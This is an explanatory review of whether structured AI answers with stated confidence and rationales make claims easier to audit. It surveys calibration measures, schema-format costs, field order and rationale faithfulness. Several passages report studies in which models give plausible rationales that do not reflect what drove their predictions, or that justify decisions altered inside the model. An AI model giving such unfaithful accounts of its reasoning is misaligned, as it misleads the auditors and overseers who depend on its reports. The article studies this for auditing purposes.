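# Structured model answers with stated confidence and reasons: do they make claims easier to audit?

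## What a structured answer contains and what an auditor asks of it

A structured answer is an AI model's output in fixed fields instead of free prose. The fields are typically a prediction (the model's answer to the question), a stated confidence (the model's written estimate of the probability that it is right) and a rationale (the reasons the model gives). Developers ask for this form because a program can file the prediction in a database, sort by the confidence and show the rationale to a person. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) describes the feature as one of the tools that developers use most. The layout also appeals to auditors, meaning anyone who checks a model's answers to judge which to accept and how often the model is wrong, because ten thousand rows with a number and a reason look far easier to check than ten thousand paragraphs. Whether they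 are easier to check depends on what an auditor can learn from each field.

### An invented inspection

The following answer is invented. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, receives a photo of a steel bracket and has to decide whether the part is sound or cracked. It returns:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prediction | cracked |
| Confidence | 0.90 |
| Rationale | A thin dark line runs from the bolt hole to the lower edge. Its jagged course fits a crack better than a machining mark. |

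An auditor can ask whether a structured answer's prediction is right, whether its stated confidence matches the error rate, and whether its rationale reports what drove the prediction.

Each question calls for different evidence. A dye test on the bracket settles whether the prediction is right. The stated confidence of 0.90 is a claim about frequency, so to check it the auditor has to collect many answers marked 0.90 and count how many were right. Neither the dye test nor the count is evidence about the rationale. To check that, someone has to find out what in the photo led the model to its prediction, for instance by altering the photo and running the model again.

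These questions can have completely different answers. Suppose the photo also shows a red tag on the bracket, and most such tags in the model's training photos were on rejected parts.

- The prediction may be right and the rest wrong. The bracket is cracked, but the model gets only seventy of every hundred answers marked 0.90 right, and the tag alone drove the prediction. With the tag painted out, the model answers "sound".
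- The confidence may fit and the rest fail. The model gets ninety of every hundred such answers right, but this bracket is one of the other ten, and the tag again drove the prediction.
- Only the rationale may hold up. The dark line did drive the prediction, just as the model wrote, but the line is a smear of oil, and only seventy of every hundred answers marked 0.90 are right.

A tester could also add the red tag to photos of sound brackets to see whether it changes the model's answer and appears in the stated reasons. A hint added this way is called a planted cue.

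*A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (Malikussaid and Gohar, 2026) describes a system of this kind built for wind-turbine blades. A detector finds damage in drone photos and attaches a label and a score, for instance missing teeth on a vortex generator (a strip of small fins that steers the airflow) at 91.3 percent confidence. A small language model then turns this description into a maintenance report with fixed fields. The full system had a hallucination rate of 4 percent, against 65 percent for a general vision-language model. But the language model works from the label, the score, the location and a matching repair procedure, without the photo, so an auditor cannot learn from its report what in the image led to the detector's finding.

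### How the model produces the fields

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the input and the text so far to compute a probability, called the token probability, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

To require a format, a developer supplies a schema that lists the fields and the type of content each may hold. The software can then rule out any token that would break the schema. In its developer guide *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI guarantees that no required field will be missing and no value will fall outside a permitted list, apart from refusals and answers that hit a length limit. The guarantee covers only the format of the answer, so "cracked" and "sound" both satisfy the schema, whichever is correct.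 *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ordering agents, which turn requests into orders, with and without an enforced schema. Across four models, the schema changed the score for correct content by between −1.7 and +4.3 percentage points. One model scored about 31 percent both with and without it.

The model generates the number in the confidence field the same way it generates the rest of the answer. The characters "0.90" were likely text after that photo and that prediction, not a readout of the probability of the token "cracked". That probability might have been 0.62, and someone who sees only the finished answer couldn't tell. A confidence estimate computed from token probabilities, or from activations (the intermediate values inside the network), is called internal confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn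 against treating stated and internal confidence as interchangeable, since either can match the model's real accuracy while the other does not. Users, and any programs that act on the answer, generally have only the stated confidence.

### Rationales before and after the prediction

Both OpenAI and Google generate the fields in the order the schema lists them, so the schema's order determines which fields can influence which others.

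If the model writes the prediction first, the rationale cannot have contributed to it. The model then writes its two-sentence rationale with "cracked" already in the text, so it is likely to describe a crack, whatever produced the prediction. If the model writes the rationale first, it computes the prediction from text that includes the rationale, and a remark about a jagged dark line can push the result toward "cracked". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls these arrangements predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. The order can also affect accuracy. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports relative losses of up to 67 percent when an ordinary left-to-right model had to answer before reasoning. Diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text in parallel, can avoid this constraint.

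A rationale written before the answer can influence it, but may not. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of five small models just before the models began to reason in writing. On most of the yes-or-no tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer well. They did worse on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning tended to help most. The written reasoning could still affect the answer. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning containing a mistake that pointed to the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though the models hardly needed written reasoning for that task.

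Difficulty seems to matter in larger models too. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues could read the final answer to easier recall questions from activations long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the written reasoning matched the internal state much more closely. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), Datta, Zhao and colleagues interrupted the model Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and forced an answer. The answer changed at some point in only 32 percent of queries. The most awkward result for an auditor is in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026). Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues altered activations to flip a model's decision about whether to call a software tool, and the reasoning that followed often justified the flipped decision.

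Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before the first field of the structured answer. The prediction may therefore be fixed by the time the model fills in the fields, even if the schema puts the rationale before the prediction.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

A rationale is faithful if it states what caused the prediction, and plausible if it convinces a reader. The bracket rationale is plausible in all three versions of the story but faithful only in the one with the oil smear. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any short account of a large computation leaves something out, so no rationale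 would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

A plausible explanation makes a wrong answer hard to spot. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan et al., 2025) describes a vision-language model that answered "noon" for a photo taken in the afternoon. Its explanation cited shadows from a sun at its peak and a clock on a building, but didn't give the time on the clock. This sounds plausible to someone who can't see the photo, but checking each detail against the image would expose the false claim about the shadows. However, a rationale can describe the image accurately and still omit what drove the prediction, as the bracket rationale omits the tag. Agreement with the image, which the paper calls "visual fidelity", therefore differs from faithfulness to the model's own process.

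People take a long time to read thousands of rationales, so researchers often use a second model, called a judge model, to score answers or rationales. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), the judge receives a question and a rationale but no image, and must return a score from 0 to 10, its own answer and a brief explanation. The score measures whether the rationale contains enough information to answer the question, so an unfaithful rationale can easily score well. The judge's output is also a structured answer, with a score and a reason, so an auditor who relies on it has to check it in the same way as the original answer.

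### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it marks 0.90 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and writes 0.90 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an auditor find the errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this kind of constant score to distinguish the two properties. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in practice, with the same confidence on right and wrong answers in some datasets. Conversely, a model that writes 0.99 on every right answer and 0.95 on every wrong one discriminates perfectly but badly overstates its chances on the wrong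 ones.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked the small model Qwen2-VL-2B to identify dishes in food photos, some of them degraded. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. On photos made coarse by shrinking and re-enlarging them, the model was right 92 times in 100, so its average confidence looked about right. But stated confidence was no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while average token probability ranked them correctly 95 percent of the time. This comparison rests on only eight wrong answers, though stated confidence also ranked answers poorly in most other conditions. When severe underexposure cut accuracy to 22 in 100, average stated confidence was still 0.87, and token probability had also lost most of its value for separating right answers from wrong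 ones.

Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration, whereas Ferdous recommends ranking as the more telling measure when the stated number hardly varies. In an audit, the choice depends on the task. An inspector with time to recheck two hundred brackets out of a thousand needs good ranking to decide which ones to pull. Calibration matters more if the task is to report how many of the thousand answers are probably wrong.

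### What would count as easier to audit

The natural baseline for judging whether structured answers are easier to audit is the same model's prediction without the confidence and rationale. Sun uses "utility" to mean whether an explanation helps people reach a concrete goal, such as predicting what a model will do or correctly accepting and rejecting its advice. Three kinds of improvement would count as utility in an audit.

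Stated confidence and rationales are useful if they help an inspector catch more errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bracket predictions are wrong and the inspector can recheck 200. Rechecking 200 at random would find about 20 of the errors. If the 200 predictions with the lowest stated confidence contain 60 errors, the confidence field is useful. A rationale is useful if inspectors who read it overturn more wrong predictions in the same time, without also overturning more right ones.

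An auditor may want to know only the error rate of a very large batch. If the rate is near 10 percent, about 385 random checks will usually put the estimate within three percentage points of the truth. Fields that indicate where the errors lie could let the auditor get the same margin with fewer checks.

**A structured answer should help an auditor better predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.** Someone who has read the bracket rationale would expect "cracked" for a part with a jagged dark line and no tag, and "sound" for a clean part with a tag. If the tag drives the model's answers, both predictions fail, and the reader would have been better off without the rationale.

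Reviewers trusting the answers or liking the rationales would not show that claims are easier to audit. A persuasive rationale for a wrong prediction makes an audit worse if it leads a reviewer to skip a check.

A system can also do well on one of these measures for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine one that explains a model's decisions by highlighting words in the input. When the model is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users would make better decisions because the strange highlights would make them suspicious, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides. An inspector who only has to sort this week's brackets could use such a system, but it would not help predict what the model will do once the factory stops using red tags.

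## How a required format changes the answer

The required format may have caused some of the errors an auditor finds in a sample of structured answers. If a model can solve a problem in free prose but fails when it has to fill in a schema, the fields meant to make checking easier have also added errors. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because "structured output" covers several mechanisms and the schemas in the experiments range from one field to about twenty-five.

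### Ways to impose a format

A developer can describe the fields in the prompt, often in JSON, a text format that puts named fields between braces. The model can still generate any token, so it may add an introduction or leave out a field. JSON mode, a setting that several providers offer, guarantees valid JSON, but not which fields appear or in what order.

Schema-constrained decoding enforces the fields as well. After ruling out the tokens that would break the schema, the software rescales the probabilities of the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

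p_C(token) = p(token) × 1[token allowed] / Z

Here p is the model's own probability for the next token, the bracketed term equals 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model has reached the prediction field for the steel bracket. It gives "cracked" a probability of 0.60, "sound" 0.25, and words outside the schema, such as "probably", the remaining 0.15. Z is 0.85, and dividing by it raises "cracked" to about 0.71 and "sound" to about 0.29.

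Developers can also force a function call, an output that names a piece of software and fills in its inputs. The model then has to start writing the inputs immediately, so it has nowhere to work out the problem unless one of them is a field for reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking the answer can't lower accuracy if the reasoning text stays the same and the schema permits the correct answer. At each step, the mask in effect divides the probability of the correct answer's next token by Z, the total probability of the tokens the schema permits. Z never exceeds 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely. The proof counts an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it, so some of the gain in accuracy comes from easier extraction. The proof doesn't cover reasoning written inside the schema, where the mask can alter the text that leads to the answer.

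### The 2024 finding

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free prose with JSON, XML and YAML on five models of the time, and much of the later work responds to it. Reasoning tended to get worse as the format got stricter. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87 percent of grade-school word problems when told simply to use JSON and 23 percent when the prompt also included a schema, though the lower figure varied enormously with the prompt's wording. On a classification task, however, Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at choosing among 49 diseases in JSON mode, possibly because the format left less room for answers outside the list.

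At least some of the loss came from the order of the fields. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words joined together, JSON mode did significantly worse than a plain request for JSON. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had put the answer field before the reason field in every JSON-mode response, so it answered before reasoning.

*Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reply by Will Kurt, who reran the same datasets and found that structure improved results. He blamed the earlier losses on prompts that weren't comparable across formats.

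### Hard mathematics and a long schema

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tried to separate the effect of a format from the effect of the long prompt that asks for it. The prompt for free reasoning had 82 characters. The JSON prompt had 1,774 and required the model to restate the problem, list the known values with their units, name likely pitfalls, check each step and suggest another method, all before the final answer. That is a lot of extra work in any format, so Fan added a control that asked for the same content in ordinary prose under headings. The test set was 100 competition problems from the hardest level of a standard mathematics benchmark. The scores are averages over three runs, in percent correct:

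| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Sonnet's score barely changed. The extra work lowered Haiku's score by 8 points, and the JSON lowered it by another 28. For GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding drops were about 9 and 19 points. On grade-school problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than four points.

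Much of Haiku's loss came from a 2,048-token limit on responses. Haiku hit that limit on 49 percent of its JSON responses, and Fan scored nearly all of those as wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its JSON score rose to 84.0 percent, higher than its score in detailed prose and within five points of free reasoning. Fan's scoring took the last number in the text when it found no final answer, so a cut-off response could look like an ordinary wrong answer. In a working system, the same response would more likely arrive as a malformed record, which an auditor would at least notice.

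GPT-4o-mini never hit the limit, and raising it increased the model's score only from 34 to 36 percent. Fan proposes that reasoning and keeping track of a schema compete for the same limited capacity. The errors fit this explanation. On problems that the models solved in free-form answers but failed in JSON, Haiku mostly skipped steps, while GPT-4o more often made arithmetic errors. But Fan had no access to the models' internals and could not measure this capacity, so the term only describes the pattern in the results.

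The tests with smaller schemas matter more for audits. A schema with only a reasoning field and an answer field is close to a structured answer with the rationale first, and it lowered scores little or not at all. Haiku scored 90.3 percent with this schema and 86.0 percent in free prose in the same batch, while GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3 percent with the schema and 59.0 percent in free prose. A schema with only an answer field cut GPT-4o's score from 56.3 to 17.0 percent.

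The evidence that Sonnet is immune is weaker than the table suggests. When Fan later reran it with the long schema, it scored 60 and 63 percent, while its other scores held steady. Fan attributes this to changes in the provider's serving software. That may be right, but the claim of immunity depends on the long-schema score, which is the one that fell. Fan also reports that a stronger model, Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2 percent in free prose to 91.0 percent in JSON on 133 competition problems. It solved ten problems only in free prose and three only in JSON, a difference that could well be due to chance.

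Letting the models reason first recovered most of the loss. Fan asked them to solve the problem in prose and then convert the solution to JSON at the end of the same response. Haiku rose from 54.3 to 82.0 percent, closing 80 percent of the gap to free reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 37.4 to 56.7 percent, closing 87 percent. But the JSON in this test was much shorter than the long schema, so some of the recovery may have come from having fewer fields to fill.

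Forcing a function call lowered accuracy the most. GPT-4o-mini scored 60 percent in free prose, 51 percent in JSON mode and 10 percent when it had to call a function. The forced call also shortened its typical response to less than half the length. When the call was optional, the model skipped it on 92 of 100 problems and scored 57 percent.

### Why other studies found little or no cost

Yuan and colleagues report that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. These scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. Format had a detectable effect in two comparisons at the stricter threshold and three at the looser one. One of these effects was a gain, from 94.0 to 97.7 percent on the last-letter task with YAML.

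These results are compatible with Fan's. Yuan and colleagues used a template with two fields, and GPT-4o already scored about 95 percent on their mathematics task. They found effects more often in small models, in 7 of 24 cases. Failing to detect an effect also doesn't rule one out. On questions about running computer systems, accuracy rose from 25 to 33 percent with JSON, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

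Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. All six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did worse on average when merely asked for a structured format, losing between 0.9 and 6.6 points. Of the four closed models, only the oldest, GPT-5-nano, did worse on average when asked for one.

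Both papers tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and got opposite results. Lee and colleagues found that it gained one point on competition mathematics when asked for JSON and three points when the provider enforced the format. Fan found that it lost 36 points. But Lee and colleagues required only reasoning and an answer, on problems of mixed difficulty, whereas Fan required about twenty-five fields, on the hardest problems, under a limit that cut off half the responses. Haiku lost nothing with Fan's own two-field schema, so the two studies agree on this model when the schemas are of similar size.

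Schema size doesn't explain why the open-weight models lost accuracy even with two fields. Lee and colleagues noticed that most structured responses were shorter than the free ones, and that correct answers most often became wrong where the length had changed most. This pattern would appear if filling in a form made a model write less reasoning. It is unknown why newer closed models avoid the loss, since their developers don't publish how they trained them.

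Studies also disagree about whether the harm comes from requesting a format or enforcing it. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and in 36 of those the instruction alone was enough to produce it. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that enforcement matched or beat free generation once the prompt and the expected format were the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a different result for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 25.3 points under enforcement, while Qwen3-8B lost only 1.2. Lee and colleagues saw a similar failure in GPT-5.4-nano, which lost 59 points on mathematics under an enforced XML grammar because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of calculating. Enforcement seems to do little harm to most models and severe harm to a few, and a developer can't tell which from a model's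 general ability.

### Explanations of images

Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, asked what happens when the required rationale becomes more formal. Four vision-language models classified photos of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects after seeing one or five labelled examples of each class. The researchers used five formats:

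- the label alone
- a short explanation in plain language
- a list of visible features
- a list of features with if-then rules drawn from the examples
- axioms in description logic, a formal language for defining classes and stating facts about their members

Accuracy fell at each step, from 93.8 percent with the label alone to 90.1 percent with axioms. The plain explanation lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, well within the noise, so nearly all of the decline came from the more formal formats. Qwen3 VL 8B accounts for roughly five-sixths of the overall decline, having dropped from 95.1 to 83.0 percent with axioms. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than a point, and LLaMA 4 Scout gained slightly. The title's claim therefore holds for formal logic on a small model, but the study gives little reason to worry that a two-sentence rationale lowers accuracy.

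A judge model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, then graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities:

| Quality | Plain explanation | Feature list | If-then rules | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the salient features | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 2.31 |
| Free of invented details | 4.46 | 4.81 | 4.77 | 4.40 |
| Counts things correctly | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.20 |
| Easy to understand | 4.95 | 4.99 | 4.92 | 3.97 |
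| Concise | 4.81 | 4.97 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Specific | 3.73 | 3.81 | 4.14 | 2.85 |
| Separates the class from the others | 3.69 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 3.10 |
| Follows the instructions | 4.70 | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Logically coherent | 4.84 | 4.89 | 4.72 | 2.97 |

The models' axioms looked like formal logic and contained few invented details, but they also contained little visual evidence from the photo. Auditors who want rationales that a program can check would therefore lose much of the evidence they need to audit the answer.

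In all four formats, explanations that named features separating the chosen class from the alternatives tended to accompany correct labels, with rank correlations between 0.21 and 0.35. This supports the explanations less than it seems to, because the judge saw the photo, the candidate labels and the model's choice, so it could often recognise a wrong label and mark the explanation down for it. To check the judge, three researchers graded 192 cases by hand. Their average scores had a rank correlation above 0.60 with the judge's on six of the nine qualities. This is decent agreement on what a good explanation looks like, but none of the nine scores measures faithfulness.

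### Prediction first or rationale first

If the model gives its prediction first, the probability of the token "cracked" depends only on the photo and the question, so a program can measure the model's internal confidence before any rationale influences it. An auditor can also ask for several rationales without changing the prediction. If the model gives its rationale first, an auditor can edit a step and see whether the prediction changes, which would not be a meaningful test if the prediction had already been written.

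Several studies have tested the effect of putting the answer before the reasoning. Accuracy fell most in arithmetic, where Yu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved only about 23 percent of grade-school problems when it had to answer first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that putting the conclusion first eliminated the benefit of a prompt meant to structure the model's reasoning.

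Results on classification are mixed. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) had models label documents and cite the passages that supported the label. The order of label and evidence made a significant difference to GPT-4's performance on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of giving the label first, but made no significant difference to Gemini 1.5's. Asking for evidence at all had a larger effect than order on two datasets, where it raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.9 and 5.0 points.

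*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the bracket example. Two small vision-language models received the same instructions, with JSON output, and only the order of answer and explanation changed. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to recognise that a photo contradicted a statement, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA-1.5-7B did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 against 62.4.

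In another task, Qwen matched a caption to one of two similar photos. Explaining first raised its accuracy from 42.5 to 71.5 percent for one set of captions and lowered it from 82.5 to 55.5 percent for their counterparts. The average barely changed, so the order mainly affected which photo the model favoured. An auditor who compared only averages would conclude that order didn't matter, although about three in ten predictions had changed. Liang and colleagues also found that untrained models broke the format more often when they explained first, for instance by rejecting all the listed options. Fine-tuning removed most of these errors.

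Training can reverse the usual advice to put the rationale before the answer. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes models trained on patient records paired with rationales that were written with the diagnosis already known. Models trained to give the rationale before the diagnosis predicted worse, and training on the same text with the diagnosis first restored their performance. This is probably because the model has to write a new patient's rationale without knowing the diagnosis, then base its prediction on a rationale that may be wrong.

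The order of fields probably matters less for models that reason before they write any field. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) added a reasoning field ahead of the label in a classification task whose definitions appeared only in the schema. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 77.1 to 97.9 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were already at or near 100 percent without it.

### Choosing a format for an audit

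The evidence supports a few choices, some of them more firmly than others.

- Let the model reason before it fills in the fields. Lee and colleagues tried a separate first call that didn't mention the format, followed by a second call to convert the answer. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. A hidden reasoning phase helped in 43 but hurt in 11. Two calls use about twice as many tokens, and the second may condense the reasoning, so an auditor should keep the original text beside the final record.
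- Ask only for fields that someone will use. *Prove What You Can* (2026) suggests that longer schemas can work if each part opens with free-text reasoning. Its system for logic problems did about as well as ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and only 0.8 percent of responses needed a format correction.
- Leave room for the whole answer, and record cut-off responses separately from wrong ones. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), tight limits left about 95 percent of the responses from two reasoning models unreadable. Free reasoning followed by extraction into a schema made at least 96 percent usable. The researchers also tagged every answer with the extraction method, so a reviewer can see which ones needed a second attempt.
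- Put the rationale first if the task takes several steps and the model has no separate reasoning phase. For simple classification, and for models fine-tuned on rationales, try both orders and compare individual predictions as well as averages.
- Before enforcing a schema, run the model that will do the work on labelled cases with and without enforcement. The 25-point loss on Llama-3.1-8B would have shown up in a small trial.

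The main experiments by Fan, Lee, Yuan, Quiles-Ramírez and their colleagues had no confidence field, so they don't show whether asking for a confidence number changes the prediction.

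## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Researchers test stated confidence by computing a few standard measures over a large set of answers they know to be right or wrong. These measures can rank the same models differently, so it matters which one a study reports.

### Four measures

In the formulas below, n is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i as a fraction, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

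The signed calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy:

G = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and a negative gap means it is underconfident. Opposite errors cancel, so a model that is very overconfident on hard questions and very underconfident on easy ones can have a gap of zero.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces this cancelling. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin b:

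ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in b − accuracy in b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin. The result depends on where the bins begin and end.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect score is zero. The expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true chance of being right, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence.

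Error-detection AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, so subtracting 0.2 from every one leaves it unchanged.

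Suppose a model inspects ten brackets, states 0.9 confidence in each answer and gets nine right. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, so the gap between them and the ECE are both zero. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and the wrong one adds 0.81, for an average of 0.09. All nine pairings of a right answer with the wrong one are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, and an inspector can't use the stated confidence to choose which bracket to recheck.

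A second model also gets nine right, but writes 0.95 on those and 0.5 on the wrong one.

| Measure | 0.9 on all ten | 0.95 on the right ones, 0.5 on the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | 0 | 0.005 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.095 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

An inspector who can recheck only one bracket would want the second model, although its ECE is worse. Part of that ECE comes from the tiny sample, because a bin with a single answer always shows an error unless the model stated a confidence of exactly 0 or 1.

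The Brier score favours the second model, but it combines several properties in one number. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a standard way to take it apart:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration error across the bins. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around overall accuracy, and a large value lowers the score. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which doesn't depend on the confidence numbers. The Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty exactly only if all answers in a bin have the same confidence. For the first model, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.09, so its whole Brier score comes from its accuracy.

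### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. There are fifty questions of each type:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over
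- mathematics in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a given day

The prompt specifies a JSON object containing a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the letter is right. It defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times.

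Some replies contained no usable letter. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted these as refusals and scored each as a random answer at 25 percent confidence, because leaving them out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better. A random answer at that confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better, compared with 0.81 for a wrong answer at 90 percent confidence. Most refusals came on word lookup, where models declined to reproduce copyrighted text, so the rule gives a fairly mild score to replies that often had nothing to do with uncertainty. GPT-5 Nano refused most often, on 18.7 percent of questions.

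Average Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table shows some of the models that never refused and one human volunteer. The last column, uncertainty, is the Brier score each would have earned by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
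|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 tied for the best score. Gemini got more questions right, while Opus gained more from varying its confidence. Flash-Lite's stated confidence hurt its score badly. Nearly all of its values were either near 25 or between 80 and 100, and it would have done much better by stating 55 every time.

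Five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence. This does not prove that they are badly calibrated. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and states 0.60 on every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.24, because uncertainty is highest when accuracy is near one half. Flash-Lite, one of the five, has an ECE of 0.344, which is stronger evidence of bad calibration than its Brier score.

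Within the GPT-5 family, the score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. It was 0.121 at high effort, but scores varied too much between runs to tell the standard and high settings apart.

The human tester scored 0.105, so a person can match the best of these models on these questions. But one volunteer's result, from a single sitting with internet access and exactly one minute per question, isn't enough to tell how people in general would do. The paper gives the tester's overall accuracy as 70.5 percent, but the tester's accuracies on the four types (88, 92, 56 and 28 percent) average 66 percent.

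The four question types differ so much in difficulty that recognising the type is enough to improve the Brier score considerably. Someone with the tester's four scores who stated 88 on every mathematics question, 92 on every spatial one, 56 on every lookup and 28 on every unknowable one would get a Brier score of about 0.157, compared with 0.224 for stating 66 throughout. This person still couldn't tell which answers within a type were wrong. A factory's batch of bracket photos is all one type of question, so a model that did well on ConfidenceBench might still be poor at identifying its own errors there.

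The prompt may also have shaped the results on the unknowable questions. It gives 25 as the confidence for a random guess, and the better models tended to write 25 on these questions even though they were right far more than a quarter of the time.

### Hard and easy questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan for *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* before collecting data. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models answered in JSON, and in five of the sets they wrote a short reasoning field first. Their average stated confidence was 88 percent, and their accuracy was 79 percent.

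That nine-point average combines overconfidence and underconfidence. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, GPT-4o got 36 percent right with an average confidence of 86 percent. On reading questions from a college entrance exam, GPT-o3 got 98 percent right with an average confidence of 76 percent. The same questions can also be hard for one model and easy for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 97 percent of the same logic puzzles at 98 percent confidence, so it was barely overconfident on them.

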